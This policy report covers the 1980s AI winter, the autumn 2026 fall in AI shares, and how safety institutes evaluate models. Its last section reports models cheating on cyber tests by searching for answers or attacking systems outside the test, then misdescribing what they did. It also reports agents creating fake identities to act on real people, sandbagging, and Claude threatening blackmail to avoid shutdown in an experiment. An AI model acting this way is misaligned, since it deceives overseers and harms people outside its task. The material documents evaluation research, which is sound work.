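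The most famous commercial example was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into complete lists of compatible parts. Its first version had 480 rules. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) reports that DEC claimed XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups sold software for building such systems. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold Lisp machines, which were expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, a popular AI programming language.

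Companies then discovered that systems meant to replace experts needed specialist staff to keep revising their rules as products and prices changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total would have been about $6 million. DEC could easily justify that expense, but a company whose systems saved a tenth as much would have lost money with the same team. A shortage of specialists had also pushed up wages.

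IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* gives a different explanation, that expert systems needed special hardware and could not compete with cheap desktop computers. This fits the Lisp machine companies, whose market collapsed in 1987 according to a timeline from the Swiss university EPFL. It explains less about the software, which could have moved to ordinary computers. Haigh compares expert systems with database software. Both began in research laboratories and reached the market through start-ups, but companies such as Oracle sold databases that ordinary firms could run, and prospered.

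### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

Governments had helped inflate the boom. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason logically and understand ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that unless the United States invested heavily in expert systems, it would lose the computer industry to Japan, as it had lost much of the television market. Britain and Europe also started programmes.

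DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. The programme cost about $1 billion over ten years, according to a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman. DARPA promised Congress direct military uses, including a self-driving vehicle. It assumed that existing methods for reasoning, vision and language would work on a large scale once computers were faster.

At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, described a worst case in which autonomous vehicles would fail within five years, Japan would give up, start-ups would close and researchers would rename their projects to get funding. He noted that some people already called this an "AI winter".

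DARPA abandoned the Strategic Computing programme's autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and according to EPFL's timeline, the programme cancelled new AI spending in 1988. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA's leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and moved on to high-performance computing. Both technical failures and the Reagan administration's budget cuts contributed to the decline. Some of the work succeeded, particularly in speech recognition, and vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University became a foundation for later self-driving cars.

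Japan ended the main Fifth Generation project in 1992, after spending more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million. Its engineers had built working parallel computers, but few customers wanted them because ordinary machines had improved so quickly. The project never came close to being the threat Feigenbaum had described, so American officials had relied on an exaggerated view of a rival to justify part of their own programme.

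### What stopped and what continued

After 1987, investors stopped funding expert-system start-ups, and AI grants became harder to get. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reaching its low point around 1999. Companies kept writing rule-based software but called it "business logic" because the name "AI" had become a liability.

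Even this second winter was not uniform. Haigh has found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The most important research continued outside what people then considered AI. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM gave up on hand-written rules of language and instead used huge amounts of text to calculate which words were likely to follow others. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, home computers could transcribe continuous speech. In the late 1980s IBM also got excellent results by applying statistics to machine translation, for which ALPAC had seen no prospect about twenty years earlier.

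Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, had almost vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to train networks with several layers by working backwards from each error to the connections that contributed to it. Ten years later, machines using Bell Labs' networks were reading handwritten numbers on cheques. These methods needed far more computing power than rule-based programs, but the fall in computer prices that ruined the Lisp machine companies eventually made that power affordable.

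### What the governments lost

The first loss was trained people. Fewer grants meant fewer places for doctoral students and junior researchers, and a government that later restores funding cannot replace those people in a year. Britain had to rebuild its support for AI after nearly a decade of neglect. Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, had studied AI at Edinburgh but made his career in the United States and Canada. The cuts may not have caused him to leave, and his career is only one example, but other countries benefited from training that Britain had paid for.

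Judging by where the research took place, governments also became less able to notice the recovery. An official who followed projects labelled "AI" in the 1990s would have seen a shrinking field, while the methods behind today's models were improving under names such as "pattern recognition" and "machine learning". IBM did not regard its speech research as AI. Some officials clearly did know about this work. The U.S. Postal Service wanted machines to read ZIP codes, so it had a reason to follow the technology whatever it was called, and it supplied Bell Labs with handwritten digits for training.

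### Two differences from today

Haigh gives three reasons why early AI depended so heavily on a few government sponsors: a handful of laboratories did most of the work, they needed expensive computers, and they had little to sell. The first two still apply to frontier AI, but today's systems earn large revenues. Customers who find a model useful will probably keep paying for it even if the next one is no better. Revenue is only partial protection, though. XCON saved DEC money every year and the wider market still collapsed, and OpenAI still spends more than it earns.

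Most of the money is also private now. Strategic Computing cost about $1 billion over a decade, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together plan capital spending of about $2 billion a day in 2026. A government could no longer cause a winter just by cancelling its grants, as it nearly could in 1973, or prevent one by increasing them if investors lost confidence. The next winter would probably begin in financial markets, and public money would matter most for work that investors have little reason to fund, such as training students and measuring progress independently.

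### Policy priorities

A government facing a stall should keep a minimum level of research and training going, with grants long enough to cover a doctorate. ALPAC's proposal for computational linguistics is a good model, since the committee separated a disappointing application from a science worth supporting. But officials might spend the money on whatever approach had just failed. If the leading American laboratories had controlled such a fund in 1988, they would probably have paid for more expert systems and few neural networks. The government should therefore reserve part of the money for competing methods and for researchers outside the dominant institutions.

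Officials should also keep testing computers on the same tasks every year. ALPAC's list of ways to improve translation began with practical methods for evaluating it. An agency that had tested the best available systems annually, including those at private companies, could have spotted IBM's progress without predicting which method would succeed.

Before making deep cuts, a government should ask separately whether a technology is useful now and whether research on it is worth continuing. Lighthill had two months, and his sponsor had its own view. A larger panel with no stake in the budget could set a date for reconsidering the cuts and specify in advance what results would justify restoring the money.

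## The 2026 fall in AI shares and the causes of a stall

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, as investors began to doubt that the industry could earn back what it was spending. AI models kept improving during the same weeks, so development had not stalled. A long shortage of money could still stall it, because companies have relied on ever more computing power to train better models.

### The fall and the partial recovery

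American share prices peaked on 6 October, when the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, was up nearly 19% for the year. The selling spread from the largest cloud companies to their suppliers. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell more than 38% in the month to 23 October, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. Share prices dropped again after the midterm elections on 3 November, in which voters backed limits on data centres. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a 4.4% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

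The Nasdaq lost the last of its 2026 gains on 20 November, according to UA.News' *Nasdaq loses 2026 gains amid AI stock sell-off*. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site summarising a *Wall Street Journal* analysis, lists how far individual companies' shares had fallen by that day. Prices then recovered, and Troise's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) described the following week as the market's best in more than a year. At the latest close, on 4 December, the S&P 500 was about 7% below its October peak and the Nasdaq about 12% below, based on figures in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026).

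| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Record high | Record close, up nearly 19% for the year | Nvidia at a record |
| 20 November | 6,910, down 11.6% from its record | Down for the year | Nvidia down 48% from its peak, Micron 53%, Oracle 60% |
| 23 November | Biggest one-day gain since April 2025 | Biggest one-day gain since April 2025 | Nvidia up 31.5% in a day |
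| 4 December | 7,297, up 6.6% for the year | 24,187, up 4.1% for the year | Nvidia down about 8% in a day, CoreWeave about 12% |

Some of Nvidia's fall had little to do with the prospects for AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November while under scrutiny over advanced chips that had ended up in China. The one-day jump on 23 November came when the company reinstated him, according to HeadTopics' *AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Rally Fades, Investors Await Fed Inflation Data*.

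The drop on 4 December followed a *Wall Street Journal* report about OpenAI, which the Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. According to the report, OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast for the quarter.

Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers between 6 and 12 November. The proportion holding more technology stock than their benchmark, minus the proportion holding less, fell from 37% to 12%, the steepest monthly drop since June 2006, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. A record net 38% thought companies were overinvesting, and 52% expected at least one hyperscaler (a company that runs very large cloud data centres) to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Kommersant's *Bank of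 America* (2026) adds that 34% named an AI bubble as the greatest risk to the world economy, up from 23% in October. Only about 3% expected a recession. The survey is good evidence that the mood changed, but most of these managers had favoured technology shares until just before the fall, so they may be no better at predicting what comes next than they were at predicting the fall.

### Models released during the fall

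OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November, days before the Nasdaq lost its gains for the year. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and five points above GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship. Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

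Other companies kept releasing models. Google introduced three versions of Gemini 4 within a month. On 1 December, Amazon unveiled an open-weight model called Ergo and Nvidia unveiled new models, Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). A launch alone is weak evidence of progress, since a company can release a model no better than its last one. The test scores are stronger evidence, at least for the tasks the tests cover.

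However, these results are weak evidence of how the fall will affect later models. Developers trained the November models mostly on chips that they or their suppliers had ordered long before October. If companies cancelled data centres in November 2026, the effect on new models might not appear until 2028.

The trouble at OpenAI also shows that better models do not guarantee higher revenue. The *Journal*'s sources blamed the slowdown largely on a weak reception for GPT-6.2, although it scored so well. Lower prices may have contributed. A customer who moved from GPT-6 Astra to the new Sol could get similar work for 15% of the price, so they would have to buy nearly seven times as much to keep OpenAI's revenue from them the same.

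### Spending and debt

The four largest hyperscalers (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta) are on course to make about $700 billion of capital investments in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027, according to The Business Times. Microsoft and Amazon, the only two that disclose their AI revenue, together earn $60 billion to $70 billion a year from AI and are spending around $400 billion on capital in 2026.

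A data centre earns money for several years, so one year's revenue does not have to cover one year's investment. If all of the $400 billion went on equipment that lasted four years, the annual cost would be $100 billion before electricity and staff. By this rough estimate, the two companies would need much more AI revenue to break even, and they plan to keep adding equipment.

Borrowing pays for a growing part of the expansion. Hyperscalers issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. In the Bank of America survey, 38% of managers named these bonds as the most likely source of a credit crisis, more than chose any other answer, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

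AI companies also finance each other. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which will fill data centres with Nvidia's chips, and has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data centre campus for OpenAI. Oracle has a contract worth about $300 billion to supply OpenAI with computing power. These arrangements can support real growth, but they make it harder to tell how much demand comes from outside the industry, and a default by one company could quickly hurt the others.

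### How a financial fall could slow AI

In The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*, Kyle Rodda, an analyst at the trading firm Capital.com, said the autumn fall reflected fears that disappointing AI revenue would lead companies to cut investment. Such a cut could slow research. When share prices fall and interest rates rise, companies have to give up more ownership or pay more interest to raise the same sum. Developers with little cash then cancel or postpone data centres, and chipmakers receive fewer orders and put off building factories. A year or more later, AI companies have less computing power than planned, both for training large models and for the smaller experiments that come first.

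Companies that depend on borrowing would have to cut back first. The yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds passed 16% in October, a level that usually signals distress (Minevich, 2026, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*). Microsoft, Google and Amazon have other profitable businesses, so they could keep building for longer. OpenAI is more exposed. It has promised to buy about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade. Spread over four years, that would be nearly $190 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of $50 billion. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, but it has cut its latest funding round from at least $30 billion to $20 billion.

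Higher interest rates alone would hurt buyers of AI chips less than buyers of longer-lived assets, because the chips have short working lives. A company that borrowed $10 billion for chips and repaid it in equal instalments over four years would pay about $2.9 billion a year at 6% interest and $3.6 billion at 16%, an increase of about a quarter. On a 30-year loan, such as one for a railway, the same rise in interest would more than double the annual payments. Chip buyers have to earn back most of the price within a few years at any interest rate, so a fall in expected revenue could hurt them more than a rise in rates. Lenders may also refuse to lend at all.

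Companies could respond by moving chips from serving customers to training models, which would protect research but reduce revenue. A rich company could also buy chips cheaply from a bankrupt competitor. That would limit the slowdown in AI progress but leave fewer companies in control of frontier AI.

### Effective compute if spending stops growing

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a third of the computation, it triples effective compute without any new chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, close to common estimates of recent trends, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If training compute stopped growing, effective compute would still triple every year.

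Companies could also hold their spending constant and still buy more computing power each year, because chips improve. The second row of the table assumes that a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year. In the last row, efficiency grows more slowly because researchers can run fewer experiments than they had planned.

| Case | Training compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Time to grow 15-fold |
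|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | ×5 | ×3 | ×15 | 1 year |
| Constant spending, better chips | ×1.4 | ×3 | ×4.2 | 1.9 years |
| Frozen compute | ×1 | ×3 | ×3 | 2.5 years |
| Frozen compute, slower efficiency gains | ×1 | ×1.5 | ×1.5 | 6.7 years |

The difference between the last two rows depends on how far algorithmic progress relies on growing computing power. Researchers find better algorithms partly by training many small models and comparing them. Some improvements appear only in larger models, so a laboratory short of chips may never discover them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a case in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, and concludes that the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow in proportion to the growth of compute. On that view, a freeze in compute would eventually stop most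 progress, and even a partial slowdown could delay some milestones by years.

Their model leaves out the possibility that AI takes over enough research to keep improving itself on the same chips. OpenAI's rating for GPT-6.2 Astra is a reason to take this possibility seriously, though OpenAI was assessing its own model. AI researchers could write and check experiments faster than people, but they would still need chips to run them. If compute froze, progress would probably slow a good deal, but a complete halt looks much less likely.

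### Other causes of a stall

Progress may stall for technical reasons before companies run short of money. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a tenfold increase in training compute reduced a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, by only about 11%. Small reductions in loss have brought large gains in useful abilities so far, but nobody has shown that they always will. Companies may also run out of good text to train on.

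Developers have responded by relying more on reinforcement learning. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that this method needs enormous increases in compute for each further gain. If he is right, companies made the gains that needed the least compute first, and progress could slow even while spending rises. New methods could prove him wrong, just as reinforcement learning proved wrong the people who expected larger models to stop helping.

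Electricity is another limit, because companies can order chips faster than utilities can build power stations and transmission lines. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned in November 2025 that the company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large quantities, and new memory factories take years to build. Micron's share price nearly quadrupled in three months and then lost more than half its value, which suggests that investors first expected a severe shortage and then lower demand.

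*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), from the research institute Epoch AI, examined power, chips, data and delays inside large computing clusters. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip manufacturing as the tightest limits. That is more than 400 times the compute used to train Grok 3. If training runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach that size less than four years after Grok 3, so physical shortages could slow developers before 2030 even if investors kept funding them.

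War can slow AI, even if no data centre is damaged, by raising interest rates or disrupting the supply of chips. The war between the United States and Iran has raised oil prices and contributed to higher interest rates. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) gives a yield of 5.01% on ten-year American government bonds on 4 December, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main rate the following week. A war over Taiwan would be far worse for AI, because factories there make most of the world's advanced chips. Companies could still use the chips they had, but most would struggle to get more or replace broken ones.

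Local opponents blocked or delayed about $200 billion of data centre projects in the first half of 2026, according to the research group Data Center Watch. A delayed project may be built later or somewhere else, so the figure overstates the loss of computing power. National limits on data centres would be harder to avoid than local opposition. Companies could also pause, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, or governments could agree on a halt.

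### Forecasts on both sides

Forecasters disagree about what happens next. Bank of America's Michael Hartnett said the euphoria about AI had ended and advised caution. Morgan Stanley's strategists said that AI spending could make 2027 "the year to embrace risk", and Goldman Sachs expected the S&P 500 to rise 17% in 12 months, to 8,700. Banks earn fees from selling shares and bonds, which is a reason to discount their optimism. James Mackintosh of the *Wall Street Journal* believes a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has burst, but thinks it is too early to say whether a larger AI bubble is bursting too.

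AI progress could continue despite a crash. Minevich expects many distressed or underused data centres between 2028 and 2031 but also expects the technology to keep advancing. He compares the boom with the building of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s, which ruined many investors but left networks that later carried the internet. But fibre stayed useful for decades, while AI chips may be profitable to run for only two to five years. If buyers waited several years to acquire a bankrupt company's chips, the chips could have little commercial value by then.

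The computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and lack a good model of the physical world and a reliable way to plan. Forecasters such as Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, expect AI to automate much of its own research, which would keep progress fast even if other sources of growth weakened.

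Recent test results fit rapid progress better than a stall. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. November's models then scored higher still on a different index. But these tests mostly cover digital work with answers that people or software can check, so they do not settle LeCun's claim about understanding the physical world. One ability could also stall while others improve, since in September Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

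### Published accounts of a stalled future

In "AI Disappoints", from the UK Government Office for Science's 2024 scenarios, AI in 2030 is only slightly beyond advanced text and image generators and narrow tools for particular jobs. Businesses struggle to use it well, and disappointed investors look for the next big technology. Safety has improved, but some people still misuse AI. Most of the public is indifferent.

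In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau", companies keep spending heavily after progress slows, so officials who watched only investment could miss the plateau for a year or more. In autumn 2026, officials could have made the opposite mistake and read falling AI share prices as a sign of a technical slowdown.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes four paths it considers plausible in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026). In the slowest, "Progress stalls", AI systems in 2030 can still quickly do many tasks that take a person hours, but they continue to make things up and fail in unfamiliar situations. Another path, "Progress slows", allows for steady but smaller improvements.

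"AI Disappoints" is badly out of date as a planning case because, by 2026, models had already passed the abilities it describes for 2030. InfoCity reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "critical" for cybersecurity risk and "high" for biological and chemical risk. If progress stalled today, governments would still have to deal with powerful models that people are learning to use and misuse. The OECD's slowest path is a better starting point, provided officials add the newest models' abilities to it.

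### Policy priorities

Governments should set bailout terms before a large AI company asks for help, because the expectation of a rescue encourages reckless lending. A lender who sees a 10% chance of losing an entire loan within a year needs about 11% interest to break even. If the lender expects the government to cover half the loan after a default, about 5.6% is enough. More companies can then afford to borrow, and taxpayers carry much of the risk.

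The usual rule for central banks in a crisis is to lend to sound firms against good collateral at a high interest rate, and to let unsound firms fail. Congress could apply a version of this rule to AI by requiring shareholders to lose their money before taxpayers pay, limiting help to services that hospitals or public agencies cannot quickly replace, and refusing to rescue a company merely to keep it ahead of competitors. Any loan should end on a fixed date and require the company to report incidents and give outside evaluators access. The hardest case would be a company whose collapse threatened banks and pension funds. The government could then support the financial system directly while letting the company go bankrupt.

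Ordinary bankruptcy also needs some preparation. A court would normally try to get the best price for creditors, and a failed AI company's most valuable asset might be the weights of a dangerous model. The US government can already block some foreign purchases on security grounds. Congress could add rules on who guards the weights during the case, who may buy them and who pays the security staff.

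If new models stopped improving much, most of the economic gains would come from using existing ones better. Governments could help schools, clinics and small firms adopt them, publish evidence about which uses save money, and rent idle data centres cheaply for university research. Public bodies should avoid relying on one struggling supplier, and their contracts should guarantee enough notice to move their work elsewhere.

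**Misuse controls.** A stall at the frontier would not stop existing abilities from getting cheaper. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $37 million in three years and $4 million in five. If efficiency grew by 1.5 times a year, the model would still cost only about $130 million in five years. Many more groups could then train such a model without safeguards. A fixed compute threshold would miss more of these models every year, so legislators should also let regulators cover models with specified dangerous abilities. They should keep access controls, screening of synthetic DNA orders and funding for cyber defence even if public interest in AI fades. Companies short of cash may cut the staff who monitor for abuse, so regulators should make this monitoring a condition of offering a powerful model.

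A slump would be a good time for governments to hire engineers and security specialists who had been too expensive. Long research grants would help keep trained people in the field, as they would have in the earlier AI winters. Agencies could pay former employees of failed companies to document how the companies' models and safeguards worked, before that knowledge is lost.

Progress could return quickly after a stall because algorithms may improve even while companies train few large models. If no one ran a large training run for three years but efficiency still tripled annually, the first new run of the old size would have 27 times the effective compute of the last one. Officials might have had no intermediate models to learn from. Governments should therefore keep records of large data centres, require notice before unusually large runs and update their emergency plans during the stall.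 They should also keep incident reporting in force, even if few incidents occur for years.

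## Safety institutes and their work in each scenario

A government needs its own evidence of what AI models can do if it wants to delay a release, supervise a national project or recognise a stall. In Britain and the United States, much of that evidence comes from AISI and CAISI, two small public bodies that cannot require a company to hand over a model or withhold one from release.

### The British and American institutes

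Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, around the time of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute to emphasise crime and national security. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

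The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and told it to focus on competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

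| | AISI (UK) | CAISI, now CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Statute of its own | None | None; a bill is before Congress |
| Annual funding | £66 million | $10 million, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Head | Henry de Zoete | Arvind Raman (acting) |
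| Assessments of models | Still publishes them | None published since June 2026 |

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the budget of Britain's AISI at about eight times that of the American CAISI, whereas Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Transformer's comparison includes the loan.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften its findings. Others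 think closeness to the president might bring it more money and attention.

CAISI still has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the institute into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

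### How a pre-release evaluation works

Safety institutes get access to the models they evaluate through voluntary agreements with companies, such as those that CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Microsoft made a similar agreement with AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. NIST says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. With full safeguards, a model's refusals could hide what it is able to do for someone who stole it or got around its restrictions. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations when it signed the May agreements, some on models that were still unreleased.

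The evaluators then choose a possible harm and design tests of the skills it would require. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes several kinds of test. The simplest are questions and hacking puzzles that a computer can mark. In harder ones, a model must write a full laboratory protocol or work through a simulated computer network. Experts also try to break the safeguards by hand.

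In an uplift study, evaluators measure how much a model helps people. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for a difficult laboratory procedure. The odds of writing a workable one were 4.7 times as high for those using AI as for those using only the internet. For example, if a fifth of the internet group succeeded, slightly more than half of the AI group did.

Next, evaluators try to get the model's best performance, a step known as elicitation. They give it tools and a scaffold, software that helps the model break a task into parts and track them. On one public software engineering test in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the success rate by almost 40% over a basic set-up. Evaluators also repeat each task, usually 10 times at AISI. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and an attacker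 may need only one success.

Test results can also be hard to score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that someone who checks only whether an AI agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made in the process. Evaluators therefore need to read the record of what the agent did.

Safety institutes send their findings to the developer, which can fix problems before release and may summarise the tests in a system card, a document that companies publish with a new model. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This is only weak evidence that CAISI found less, since some of its work is classified.

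The company then decides whether to release the model. Officials can intervene only if they have some other power to do so, and they need not follow the institute's advice. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export order forced the company to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Transformer attributes the order mainly to a struggle among people close to the president. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

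### Results from 2026

In July 2026 AISI published a study of cheating in cybersecurity tests. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems. Each task had clear rules, and nobody prompted the models to break them. All five broke the rules in some runs, as reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some searched the internet for answers, and others attacked systems outside the test.

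| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs. If AISI ran the others about as often, the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the differences among the three GPT models could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks training methods matter more. The true rates may be higher, because another AI system checked for cheating and could have missed some.

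Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check, because they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. An evaluator who relied only on the scores could overestimate a model's skill and miss its willingness to break rules.

AISI had a more serious problem during one of its own cyber evaluations. It had given agents the internet access an attacker would have, and in a few runs they acted against real people outside the test. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes what is probably the same incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos created fake identities to win people's approval. Researchers stopped it after about an hour.

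The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reviewed how it designs them. It then resumed most of its testing. Government testers can cause the same accidents as companies, so laws on incident reporting should cover both.

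In a third study, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap is similar for future models, officials who find a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model may have only about half a year before anyone can download an open model with similar skills. The study covers only cybersecurity, so the gap could differ in biology or other fields.

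### What tests can miss

Evaluators may miss some of what a model can do, because they have limited time and users may invent better scaffolds after its release. AISI accepts that it may generally underestimate what models can achieve. Test results are therefore much more convincing when they reveal a dangerous ability than when they reveal none. Institutes can reduce the problem by retesting models after release and recommending safeguards before a model reaches the danger threshold.

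Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model never broke the rules in 475 independent runs, its true rate of rule-breaking could still be about 0.6%. At a million runs a day, that would mean about 6,000 daily violations. No practical amount of testing before release can rule out behaviour that is rare but still matters at that scale, so companies have to keep monitoring their models after release.

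A model might also recognise a test and behave differently. By 2025, AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag (deliberately perform badly) when told to, but it had no evidence of a model trying to do so unprompted. That is only partly reassuring, because successful sandbagging would be hard to detect and newer models are more capable. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, study a model's internal calculations and compare its test results with records of real use. The last two methods require much more access than companies usually give outside testers.

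Some critics worry instead that tests exaggerate the danger. In July 2025 AISI researchers criticised many studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Critics raised such objections to an Anthropic experiment in which Claude threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that the experimenters had set out to produce blackmail and closed off the model's other options. Defenders reply that extreme tests reveal what a model might do in the wrong circumstances. Such results are useful warnings, but they do not measure how often the behaviour would occur in normal use.

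Tests are also becoming less useful for justifying a model's release. Developers used to argue that a model was safe because its low scores showed it could not cause much harm. Lawrence Chan of METR predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from January 2025, that this argument would stop working as models improved. It no longer works for cybersecurity, where OpenAI gives its GPT-6.2 models a "critical" risk rating. Evaluators now have to judge whether safeguards would contain a model that is known to be dangerous. This is harder than testing what the model can do, because they have to anticipate what attackers will try.

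Safeguards vary widely. AISI found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to bypass one model's protections against certain requests as to bypass those of a model released six months earlier. It still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

### The international network

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to AISI, often with British help. Governments agreed in 2024 to link their institutes in an international network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its members exchange research and practise testing models together. The network has no authority over companies and cannot require a member to share a model.

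The British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. The network's first exercise, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore, used Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 so that every institute could run the same model. A later exercise tested AI agents in several languages, since a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with it in another language.

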